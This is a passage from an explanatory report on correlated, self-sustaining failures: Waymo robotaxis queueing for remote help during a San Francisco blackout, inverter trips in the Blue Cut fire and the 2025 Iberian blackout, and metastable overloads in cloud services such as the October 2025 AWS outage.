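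Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Cars can still be on the road after rides end, and one driving to a depot may have to cross the same dark junctions as one with a passenger.

### Twenty helpers for 400 cars

A small calculation shows how a system can work for hours and then seize up. Suppose a fleet has 400 cars and 20 remote helpers, and each request takes a helper 30 seconds. Together the helpers can answer 40 requests per minute. On an ordinary day each car needs help once every 40 minutes, so about ten requests arrive per minute. On average five helpers are busy, and cars hardly wait.

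Now suppose that a blackout makes each car ask after every 4 minutes of driving. The helpers cannot keep up, so they answer 40 requests per minute without a break. Every car goes through a cycle of driving for 4 minutes and then standing still for *W* minutes until it has its answer. The number of cars equals the number that complete the cycle per minute multiplied by its length, so

400 = 40 × (4 + W)

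W = 400/40 − 4 = 6 minutes

If 40 cars stop each minute and each stays stopped for 6 minutes, 240 cars are stationary at any moment. The table gives the results for other intervals, assuming requests are evenly spread.

| Driving time between requests | Time stopped per request | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 40 min | 0.5 min | 5 |
| 20 min | 0.5 min | 10 |
| 8 min | 2 min | 80 |
| 4 min | 6 min | 240 |
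| 2 min | 8 min | 320 |

Doubling the requests from the ordinary level barely changes the wait. The wait starts to grow quickly once the cars drive for less than about 9.5 minutes between requests. If the situations are also harder to judge and each answer takes a minute, cars that ask after every 4 minutes of driving wait 16 minutes, and 320 of them are standing still at any given time.

Operators could not predict this from experience on ordinary days. When cars ask for help independently, they usually make between about 4 and 16 requests per minute, so a capacity of 40 looks excessive. In the blackout, the requests are no longer independent because every car meets dark signals at the same time. This is *correlated switching*, in which many units change mode at once, here because they share an environment. Each car is behaving as its designers intended, and a 30-second pause at a confusing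 junction would be a minor delay for the sake of safety if only a few cars were pausing.

Hiring enough helpers for the worst evening is expensive. When each car asks for help every 4 minutes, the fleet would need 45 helpers to prevent a backlog, and about 40 of them would have nothing to do on ordinary days. Withdrawing cars is cheaper. With 180 cars on the road instead of 400, the existing helpers can just keep up, and 160 cars are moving at any moment. The same number are moving when all 400 are out, because the helpers can release only 40 cars per minute in either case, so the other 220 cars only obstruct traffic.

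However, the withdrawal has to start early. In this example, about 150 cars are standing still four minutes after the surge begins, and about 220 after ten minutes. Waymo suspended its service roughly 55 minutes after its requests surged.

Real queues can be worse than this one because stopped cars block each other. Smith noticed this in pictures of the blackout and suggests that the order in which requests are answered matters. If five cars are stuck in a line and the front car sent its request last, a first-come, first-served system answers four cars that cannot move before it reaches the one blocking them. Smith also suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have lengthened the delays, though this is speculation in Waymo's case. Waymo told the city in March that it had since begun to prioritise operational problems by urgency.

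The invented fleet has one helper for every 20 cars. Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give its ratio, according to SFCTA.

### Telling the whole fleet about a blackout

Waymo's main remedy is a setting that marks a whole region as blacked out. A car in that region has more reason to believe that a signal is dark when it looks dark, so it needs to contact remote assistance less often. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that a Waymo executive went further at the March hearing, saying that cars told of a regional outage don't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights at all.

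The reasoning behind the setting is sound. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 1,000 is dark, and that a car mistakes one working signal in 10,000 for a dark one, perhaps because of glare. Out of a million signals, about 1,000 are dark and another 100 only look dark to the car. About one apparently dark signal in 11 is therefore working, so the car has good reason to ask a helper. If a blackout darkens 90% of the signals, a million signals include 900,000 dark ones and only ten misread ones. The chance that an apparently dark signal is working falls to about one in 90,000, so asking is hardly worth a helper's time.

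In the queue example, cutting the requests back to one every 40 minutes would reduce the number of stationary cars from 240 to five, more quickly than any realistic amount of hiring could.

The new risk is that someone marks the wrong region. If Waymo marked a district where the power was on, one in 11 of the signals that looked dark to its cars would be working, but no human would check them. A fleet that crossed 20,000 signals there in an evening would mistake about two working signals for dark ones. At each, a car would stop, wait for a gap and cross, possibly against a red light and in front of drivers who had a green one. Most of these crossings would probably be harmless, because the car still looks for other traffic. But the wrong setting would affect every car in the region at once, whereas a remote worker's mistake affects one car.

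The setting is perhaps more likely to stay on after power returns than to miss a region that has lost power, since power often returns street by street. It should therefore expire unless someone renews it, and the region could shrink automatically as cars detect working lights. If a region without power isn't marked, the queue returns. Judging by December, that is the more probable source of harm, so the setting seems worth having, although Waymo's answer to the commission about the blackout includes no test results for it.

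Waymo has also installed an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can react sooner. Both remedies address one cause, but an earthquake, thick smoke or a flood could produce just as many requests about other things. An alert based on the length of the queue would catch those too.

### When nobody answers

A car should also have a sensible fallback if no reply comes. It could wait, say, a minute and then look for a place to pull over. This would clear the lane, although a fleet of hundreds might soon run out of free kerb. Or it could treat the junction as a four-way stop without confirmation, a response now preset in the blackout setting.

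The question would have been more urgent if the blackout had also taken down the mobile network. Smith points out that the cars could not then have received remote assistance. The regional setting might not have reached them either. Waymo's filing does not discuss this case.

The first version of the UN regulation leaves out remote assistance. A British paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, raises the possibility of new requirements for how a car performs when it lacks the remote support it expects. A workplan for amendments, put forward in November by China, the European Union, the United States and others, aims for intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide. The US road safety regulator is collecting comments until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may cover remote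 assistance and emergency workers.

Shanghai already regulates the staffing of driverless cars. Under rules that took effect on 30 October 2026, the operator of a driverless test or demonstration car must send staff within 15 minutes if the car becomes immobilised. Each remote safety officer may look after one car by default and up to three with official approval, according to the same guide. At one officer for every three cars, the fleet of 400 in the example would have 134 officers, about three times as many as it needs to avoid the queue. The company would lose much of the saving from having no drivers, and it would be paying most of these officers to wait.

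San Francisco has asked California for more flexible rules, with duties that grow with the size of the fleet. It wants operators to write emergency plans, consult the city about them and rehearse them with its emergency services, on the road if necessary. It also wants data on the number, length and location of stops, which operators have treated as confidential. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking needed to address. At the March hearing, however, its representatives apologised for the disruption and acknowledged that firefighters and police should not have to move its cars.

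## Power plants that disconnect to protect themselves

When the electricity grid behaves abnormally, a solar or wind plant can protect its equipment by disconnecting, or *tripping*. Like the Waymo cars that stopped at dark traffic lights, plants can all do this at once because they meet the same disturbance. The grid then loses generation when it is already under stress. On 28 April 2025, a rapid series of trips led to a blackout in Spain and Portugal.

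### Voltage, frequency and inverters

*Voltage* is the electrical pressure that drives current through the wires. It varies from place to place across a grid, and engineers often give it as a multiple of its intended value, so 1.1 units on a 400 kV line means 440 kV. *Frequency* is the number of cycles alternating current completes per second. It is normally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, and nearly the same across a connected grid. It falls when customers use more power than the plants supply.

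Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Voltage rises near equipment that supplies reactive power and falls near equipment that absorbs it. A long power line supplies reactive power when it carries little current and absorbs it when it carries a lot, so voltage tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded. Operators can then lower the voltage by connecting *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power.

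Solar panels produce direct current. An *inverter* uses fast electronic switches to turn this into alternating current in step with the grid, and most modern wind turbines connect through similar electronics. Too much voltage or current can destroy the switches, so software disconnects the inverter when its measurements cross a threshold.

A plant's owner has good reason to choose a sensitive trigger. Suppose that a 100 MW plant sells power at €50 per megawatt-hour and stays off for five minutes after each trip. A trip then costs the owner

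100 × (5/60) × 50 ≈ €417

If staying connected could ruin €1 million of equipment, tripping pays once the chance of damage exceeds about 0.04%. But this calculation doesn't include the harm to customers who lose power if too many plants trip. A trip that is right for the plant can therefore be a false switch for the grid. To limit such trips, *ride-through* rules require plants to stay connected during disturbances of a specified size and duration.

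### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused 15 faults on high-voltage lines. None of them cut off a solar plant directly, but solar output fell by 1,178 MW after a short circuit at 11:45 am. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets and enforces standards for the grid, investigated the loss in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

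Inverters that misread the frequency accounted for about 700 MW. Their settings made them trip within 10 milliseconds if the frequency reached 57 Hz. The grid's real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz, but the short circuit distorted the voltage wave and abruptly shifted its timing. Over a very short period, such a shift looks like a change in frequency. To make a 60 Hz wave look like a 57 Hz one for 10 milliseconds, it only has to fall behind by

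(60 − 57) × 0.01 = 0.03 cycles

This is about 11 degrees of a full cycle. Averaged over five seconds, the same shift would change the reading by only 0.006 Hz.

The settings came from a misunderstanding of NERC's standard, which listed "instantaneous trip" for frequencies of 57 Hz or less in the western grid. Many manufacturers thought this meant that inverters had to trip at those frequencies. NERC's investigators recommended clarifying that inverters may trip if their equipment needs protection, but don't have to.

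Another 450 MW or so was lost to *momentary cessation*, in which an inverter stays connected but stops supplying current. Most inverters did this when voltage fell below 90% or rose above 110% of its nominal value. The protection system cleared the short circuit in about 42 milliseconds, but the paused inverters took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 MW tripped because of excess current on the direct-current side, which the manufacturers could not yet explain.

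The western grid could absorb a loss of this size. In earlier years, losing 1,344 MW had lowered its settled frequency by an average of 0.1 Hz, and the drop at the lowest point was about 1.5 times as large. At that rate, losing 1,178 MW should lower the frequency to a minimum of 59.866 Hz, almost exactly the value recorded.

NERC simulated a severe fault on a very sunny day, with every inverter set to pause when voltage fell below 90% of its normal level. About 7,200 MW paused at once. If the inverters returned to full output within ten seconds, the grid did not automatically cut off any customers. If they all tripped instead, the frequency fell to about 59.37 Hz, low enough for the grid to cut some customers off. NERC called this an absolute worst case, since inverters do not generally trip at that voltage. Lowering the threshold to 75% reduced the affected output to about 5,400 MW.

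After the fire, the manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency agreed with California's grid operator to add a delay of five seconds before a low-frequency trip and two seconds before a high-frequency one. They also agreed to cut the wait before reconnecting after a trip from about five minutes to 150 seconds. NERC recommended that paused inverters return to full output within five seconds if they could.

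Older equipment limited what the industry could change. One manufacturer said 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage. Some inverters came from companies that no longer existed.

Large losses of solar output continued. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers another wildfire in October 2017. In a podcast, Western Power Pool describes a later fault that cut output by about 1,000 MW, the fifth event in the series that began with Blue Cut.

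### The Iberian blackout

Blue Cut's inverters mostly responded to low voltage or a false frequency reading, whereas in Spain the voltage was too high. ENTSO-E, the European grid operators' association, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) summarises the panel's findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) describes the sequence of events in more detail.

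Late that morning, Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW. Power on the grid then began to swing back and forth. The first oscillation lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, with a swing about every 1.6 seconds, and the panel traced it to power electronics in one area of southern Spain. The second lasted from 12:19 to 12:22, with a swing every five seconds, and followed a known pattern in which distant parts of the European grid move against each other.

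Operators calmed the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting power lines. These measures left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and had not reconnected all of them.

At 12:32 the main 400 kV grid was still below 420 kV. Over the next minute, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. For example, a plant that absorbs 16 megavars (the unit of reactive power) while producing 80 MW would absorb only 8 at 40 MW. So as the plants produced less, they did less to hold the voltage down.

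Before the larger trips began, smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW, and local networks drew about 317 MW more from the main grid, partly because rooftop solar panels tripped.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW trips across several provinces |
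| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Each plant that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants. The safety margin was very small because Spain let its 400 kV grid reach 435 kV at times, yet required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Most of Europe kept to 420 kV. Some Spanish plants were set to disconnect below the required voltage, and some tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

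The grid has its own fallback mode, *load shedding*, which automatically cuts off some customers when frequency falls so that the remaining plants can supply the rest. Load shedding worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because it responds to frequency and the main problem was voltage. It can make high voltage worse, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US non-profit. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, just as cutting exports does.

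More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel's simulations do not support the common explanation that the blackout happened because Spain had too few heavy spinning generators, whose *inertia* slows changes in frequency. Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with Europe when the simulated grid had more inertia. Having more spinning generators online might still have helped, because they can also absorb reactive power.

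Some of this capacity was already installed. About 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, but operators had to choose and switch the rest by hand, and they had less than a minute before the Granada transformer tripped.

### Restoring the power

Most power plants need electricity from the grid to start, so after a total blackout operators begin with *black-start* plants, often hydroelectric, which can start without it. They use these to power small separate grids, called islands, which they gradually join together. They can also bring in power from a neighbouring country.

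Spain used both methods, drawing power from France and Morocco. Attempts to build islands failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to reconnect those regions from neighbouring ones. Some black-start plants were hard to start, telephone links failed, and uncontrollable solar output made the islands unstable. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 12:22 am, and Spain's main grid at about 4 am.

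Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, later inspected nine hydroelectric plants and one distribution company and called the recovery "swift and effective" (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). But some plants in the contingency plans had been unavailable, and nobody had tested the whole process. ENTSO-E's panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years.

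### Who was responsible

The panel established how the voltage rose and how the trips spread, but did not assign legal responsibility. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), experts from two unaffected grid operators led the panel. Its members also included people from the CNMC and Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's grid. pv magazine reports that some trips remain unexplained because of missing data.

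In its investigation, Red Eléctrica (2025) blames the power plants. It maintains that some tripped when they should have stayed connected, that others broke the rules on voltage control, and that its own planning was appropriate.

The generating companies blame Red Eléctrica. The president of their association, Aelec, said Red Eléctrica had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from spinning generators that turn in step with the grid. The president also said it had failed to fix a weakness in voltage control despite repeated warnings, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). EPRI's review partly supports this. It found that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled was the lowest of 2025, and that one had become unavailable the night before and was not replaced. Two of the generating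 companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, though EPRI says it does not assign blame.

There had been warnings. According to figures shown to an inquiry at the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of Spain's parliament, disconnections of plants and customers rose 4.5-fold between 2021 and 2023. More followed on 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout.

The Spanish government spread the blame more widely. Its committee identified insufficient voltage control, oscillations and "apparently improper" disconnections as the main factors, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. It also ruled out a cyberattack. When asked whether the head of the grid operator should resign, the minister responsible called the committee's report an analysis and "not any kind of trial", according to Daily Sabah's *‘Overvoltage’ triggered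 major April blackout, Spain says*. The government also denies that Spain's reliance on renewables exposed the grid to a blackout, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026).

The operator's and the generators' accusations can both be true. Red Eléctrica may have scheduled too few plants to control voltage, and some of the scheduled plants may have controlled it poorly. ENTSO-E's panel found that several large conventional plants met their required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time. But the rules set no standard for how quickly plants should respond and no financial penalty for falling short.

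It is also hard to say who caused a particular trip. Many renewable plants connect through substations that belong to other companies, and EPRI notes that protection at these substations tripped during the cascade, so a plant could go offline even if its own inverter settings were correct. The regulator's March press note, CNMC (2026), also mentions the complexity of connections that several producers share.

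In April 2026 the Spanish regulator CNMC opened cases over suspected breaches against Red Eléctrica and against plants belonging to Endesa, Naturgy, Iberdrola and Repsol, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026). The CNMC does not consider these suspected breaches the direct cause of the blackout, according to MLex's *Spanish regulator opens sanction probes over suspected breaches tied to blackout* (2026).

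The first proposed fines are for minor breaches and cannot exceed €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that only three cases involve very serious breaches, including one against Iberdrola and one against Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company. The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

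### A cascade of 100 plants

A hypothetical grid of 100 plants shows how the plants' voltage thresholds affect a cascade. Each plant that disconnects raises the voltage by 0.0005 units. If every plant is set to disconnect at 1.10 units, a single rise above that level takes all 100 offline.

Now suppose that the thresholds are 0.001 apart, so the first plant trips at 1.100, the second at 1.101 and so on. An excursion trips the first ten. Together they raise the voltage by 0.005, which trips five more. Those five raise it by 0.0025, which trips two or three more, and the additions keep shrinking. The total is about

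10/(1 − 0.5) = 20

Each trip causes 0.5 further trips on average. This number is the voltage rise per trip divided by the gap between thresholds. If it reaches 1, the cascade does not die out.

| Gap between thresholds | Further trips caused by each trip | Total if 10 trip at first | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.25 | about 13 | 1.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | about 20 | 1.20 |
| 0.0006 | 0.83 | about 60 | 1.16 |
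| 0.0005 | 1 | 100 | 1.15 |

Small differences between plants' thresholds are therefore not enough to prevent a cascade. Spain's two connection limits, 435 and 440 kV, are 0.0125 units apart. If the 100 invented plants spread their thresholds evenly over that range, each trip would cause about four more. Lowering some thresholds to widen the range doesn't solve the problem either, because plants with very low thresholds trip during disturbances the grid could otherwise withstand.

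Staggering also costs some owners more than others. The plants with the lowest thresholds trip most often and lose the most sales. The plants with the highest thresholds need equipment that can survive 1.20 units, or 480 kV on a 400 kV grid. Customers and the other plants get most of the benefit, so an owner has little reason to volunteer for either end of the range.

A grid operator could compensate owners for lost sales. At €417 per trip, this would cost about €8,300 for 20 plants, which is trivial compared with the cost of a blackout. Tougher equipment would probably cost far more than the compensation. Rotating the thresholds each year would share the lost sales fairly, but every plant would then need equipment built for the highest threshold.

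Reducing the effect of each trip may be cheaper. If the remaining plants absorbed enough reactive power to halve the voltage rise per trip, from 0.0005 to 0.00025 units, a gap of 0.0005 between thresholds would limit the cascade to 20 plants. The highest threshold would be 1.15 instead of 1.20.

### Ride-through rules and voltage control

ENTSO-E's panel recommended this kind of voltage control. Instead of absorbing reactive power in proportion to its output, a plant would absorb more when the voltage rose and less when it fell. The capacity available depends on the inverter's rating. An inverter rated at 100 megavolt-amperes and producing *P* megawatts can absorb up to

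√(100² − P²)

megavars. At 80 MW this is 60 megavars, and at 40 MW it is about 92. Under the fixed-proportion rule, the plant in the earlier example halved its absorption from 16 megavars to 8 when its output fell, although its inverters had room to absorb much more.

Spain had for years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability, and it planned to start in late 2025, according to EPRI (2025). Using inverters that can already control voltage should be much cheaper than building tougher ones.

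The panel also recommended that Spain keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, as other European countries do. This would keep the voltage at least 15 kV below the level at which Spanish plants may disconnect. It further recommended switching shunt reactors automatically, checking plants' protection settings, investigating unexpected trips in ordinary operation and requiring small solar installations to ride through high voltage. None of these recommendations is binding, so progress depends on national regulators and grid operators.

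In July 2025, the US federal energy regulator approved PRC-029-1, a ride-through standard specifically for inverter-based plants. The standard in force during the Blue Cut fire covered the settings of protective relays, which many inverters do not use. The new standard requires the plant itself to ride through a disturbance, but exempts some older equipment that cannot comply.

*Grid-forming* inverters could do more to support the grid. An ordinary inverter measures the grid's voltage wave and follows it, which is why the Blue Cut inverters reacted to a distorted wave. A grid-forming inverter produces its own voltage wave and adjusts its current to maintain it, much as a spinning generator does. It can therefore resist a sudden change in voltage almost immediately and, with a suitable power source, help restart an island after a blackout.

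The panel's simulations suggest that such inverters would have helped in Spain mainly by absorbing reactive power, since adding inertia alone did not prevent the collapse. Ordinary inverters with voltage control could have absorbed much of that power too. Both types can carry only slightly more than their rated current, and neither can help once it has tripped, so both still need suitable protection thresholds.

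## Cloud services that cannot leave their emergency state

A cloud service runs software and stores data for its customers on many networked computers. When some of these computers slow down or fail, other programs react automatically in ways that can add to the load. A similar loop occurred among Spain's power plants, where each plant that tripped raised the voltage and caused others to trip. In a cloud service, the loop can continue for hours after engineers have repaired the original fault.

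### Retries, failover, load shedding and health checks

A program that gets no answer within a set time, called its *timeout*, usually sends the request again, which is a *retry*. In *failover*, the program sends the request to another copy of the service. In *load shedding*, an overloaded service rejects some requests so that it can answer the rest. Monitoring software sends each server regular test messages, called *health checks*, and directs customers away from any server that fails them.

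A client usually retries a request because the reply is late. Retrying solves the problem if the network lost a message, but makes it worse if the server is overloaded. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), argues that retries mostly do harm in real systems because overload so often triggers them (Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*).

### An overload that sustains itself

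A *metastable failure* is an overloaded state that sustains itself after its original cause has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes a general framework for these failures, with simplified examples from Facebook. A service is *stable* if its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload. It is *vulnerable* if it works normally but a temporary overload could cause a metastable failure.

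Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. Its clients, the programs that send the requests, give up on each attempt after two seconds and retry twice. A fault then stops the service for a minute. Every request fails, so clients send each one three times and the load rises to 240 a second.

When engineers repair the fault, the service can again handle 100 requests a second, but 240 are arriving and a long queue has formed. By the time the service reaches a request, the client has stopped waiting. The service processes it anyway, the client counts the attempt as a failure, and the load stays at 240.

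If *n* new requests arrive each second and all of them fail, the load is 3*n* requests a second. The queue shrinks only if 3*n* is less than 100, so new requests have to fall below about 33 a second.

| Retries allowed | Load if every request fails | New requests must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 | 160 | 50 |
| 2 | 240 | 33 |
| 4 | 400 | 20 |

The service effectively has unintended hysteresis. It becomes overloaded only when more than 100 requests arrive per second, but it recovers only when new requests fall below 33 per second.

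Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, prove a general version of this limit. A service can never have a metastable failure if its normal load is below

normal capacity / (largest increase in load × largest reduction in capacity)

where both terms in the denominator are factors. In the example they are 3 and 1. If overload also halved the service's capacity, the second factor would be 2 and the limit would fall to about 17 requests a second. If clients retry without limit, no load is low enough to be safe.

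### How common these failures are

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 likely metastable failures. They added one from Twitter, where some of them worked, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages in the previous decade were metastable failures. The outages in the sample most often lasted between four and ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

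Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' mistakes, such as faulty updates, triggered about 45% of them, and surges in load triggered about 35%. Operators recovered from more than half of the failures by shedding load. Huang and colleagues studied only outages serious enough for a public report. The reports often left out details, so the researchers had to judge which cases to include.

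Their experiments are stronger evidence about the mechanism. They ran a database on three servers, with a client that made about 6,200 successful requests a second. The client waited up to three seconds for each reply and retried up to four times. They then temporarily cut the main server's processing power.

| Cut in processing power | Duration | Request rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 s | Normal | Recovered |
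| 80% | 10 s | Normal | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 s | Normal | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 s | About 30% lower | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, the client was soon making about 20,000 attempts a second, of which only about 600 succeeded. A difference of one second or two percentage points turned a brief slowdown into a lasting failure, so an operator who has seen a service survive many faults can't be confident that it will survive a slightly larger one.

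The Twitter failure involved a different loop. During a test at peak load, requests queued up and filled the servers' memory. The servers then spent more time on *garbage collection*, which frees memory that programs no longer need, and less time on requests, so the queue grew. Operators shed load three times, but the share of successful requests kept falling even after the load had returned to its pre-test level, and recovered only when they restarted the service.

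Engineers who misunderstand the loop can strengthen it. After an outage in April 2013, the music service Spotify added detailed logging of failed requests to help find the cause. In a second outage that June, the logging increased the work needed to handle each failure, which added to the overload.

Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems. This criticism seems fair, although the paper's common framework helped Huang and colleagues recognise the same pattern in outages that engineers had given many different names.

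### Breaking the loop

Limiting the length of a service's queue can let it recover by itself. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated server that handles ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the server stays overloaded if its queue can hold 150 requests, but recovers if the limit is 35.

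The wait is probably the reason. A full queue of 150 requests takes about 15 seconds to clear, so clients have given up before the server reaches them. A full queue of 35 takes about 3.5 seconds, so the requests the server accepts still succeed.

In the model, the system with the longer queue will probably drift towards lasting overload once about 40 requests are queued and at least 30 more are waiting to retry. Operators should start shedding load before that point, while the system can still recover.

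*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model in which requests are tokens moving through queues. It proves that a metastable state requires a feedback loop, because without one the effects of any disturbance disappear after a fixed number of steps. A loop alone is not enough, since an ordinary queue has one and still drains.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces metastable failures to parts that each stabilise themselves but destabilise one another, much like the two stable controllers that become unstable when alternated. For example, a client retries to get its answer while a server works through its queue. Each response is sensible alone, but together they fill the server's time with useless work.

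They argue that changing the order of work is often better than the usual remedy, shedding load. If the service in the worked example answers new requests before retries, it answers all 80 new requests each second in time, so they cause no further retries. The remaining capacity of 20 requests a second clears the existing retries. The service doesn't have to turn customers away, but it must be able to distinguish retries from new requests. This change would probably not have solved Twitter's problem, because that loop did not depend on retries.

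Metastable failures don't always look like overload. In one incident described by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, the number of active servers at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users kept rising and falling.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia started an outage that lasted more than 14 hours. It crippled the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). The account below follows AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), and all times are Pacific.

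The outage began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly drew up new lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, published them. The copies worked independently so that a fault in one would not stop the others.

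That night one Enactor was running very late. It had checked that its list was newer than the published one, but only once, before it started. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address record, a second Enactor had published a much newer list, and the late Enactor overwrote it with the old one. The second Enactor's routine clean-up then deleted the old list, which was now in use. The deletion emptied the record at 11:48 pm and prevented every Enactor from publishing a replacement, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. They finished at 2:25 am.

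By then a second problem had developed with the virtual servers that AWS rents out. A management program holds a lease on each physical machine that hosts them and checks the machine's state every few minutes to keep the lease active. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on machines without a lease.

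When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew the leases, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and the program then queued more. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after the original cause had gone. Engineers had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the computers that ran the program, which emptied their queues. All the machines had leases by 5:28 am, three hours after the DNS repair.

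The recovery then caused a third problem. New virtual servers needed network settings, but a backlog delayed them. The health-check system began using some of the servers before their settings arrived, so they failed their checks even though nothing was wrong with them. The system removed these working servers from service, restored them when they next passed a check, and then removed them again.

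This alternation overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 am engineers switched off the failover, and the available healthy capacity returned to service.

They also had to restrain several other automatic responses.

| Automatic response | What engineers did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Starting new virtual servers on request | Limited the requests | From early morning, easing from 11:23 am to 1:50 pm |
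| Replacing the computers behind Redshift, a data-analysis service | Stopped the backlog of replacements from growing | 6:45 am |
| Running background jobs in Lambda, which runs customers' code | Slowed them so that more urgent jobs could run | During the morning, easing until 2:15 pm |
| Failover after failed health checks | Switched it off | 9:36 am to 2:09 pm |
| Publishing DynamoDB's addresses | Switched it off worldwide | Until AWS fixes the fault |

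Removing servers that fail health checks can be dangerous even when the checks are accurate. University course slides titled *Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability* describe a "killer health check", which removes an overloaded server and pushes its work onto healthy ones. Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second and share a load of 850 requests a second. If the checks remove one server, the others can still handle the load, at about 94 requests a second each, but if they remove two, the remaining eight receive about 106 each and begin to fail too.

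A cap on how many faulty servers a system can remove keeps it from overloading the rest. Ten servers with a few faulty ones may be better than eight overloaded ones. AWS promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, can remove during failover.

During the outage, AWS's Support Center moved to another region as planned. It was also designed to bypass its account-checking system if that system failed to respond successfully. But the system returned invalid answers instead of failing, so the bypass did not start and legitimate customers could not manage their support cases for almost three hours.

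### Returning to normal

Restoring a service is difficult partly because work accumulates during the outage. Suppose that operators of the service in the worked example limit new requests to 30 a second for an hour, when customers want to make 80. If customers postpone the other 50 instead of giving up, 180,000 requests are waiting at the end of the hour. The service has only 20 requests a second to spare above its usual load, so clearing them takes

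180,000/20 = 9,000 seconds

or two and a half hours. If the operators remove the limit all at once, the postponed requests arrive together and can cause a second overload.

AWS therefore removed its limits in stages over almost two and a half hours, and restored automatic failover only after new virtual servers were working normally. It also promised to limit the rate of incoming network changes according to the length of the queue. Such a limit can tighten automatically before the backlog becomes unmanageable and relax as it clears.

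A restart is quicker because it discards the queued requests. This is harmless if clients have already given up on those requests, but not if the queue contains the only record of a customer's order. If clients keep sending three times as many requests as usual, a new queue forms. A permanent latch, like the one in a pacemaker's Safety Mode, would make no sense for a server because engineers can restart it at will. They still need a tested procedure for restarting thousands of servers.

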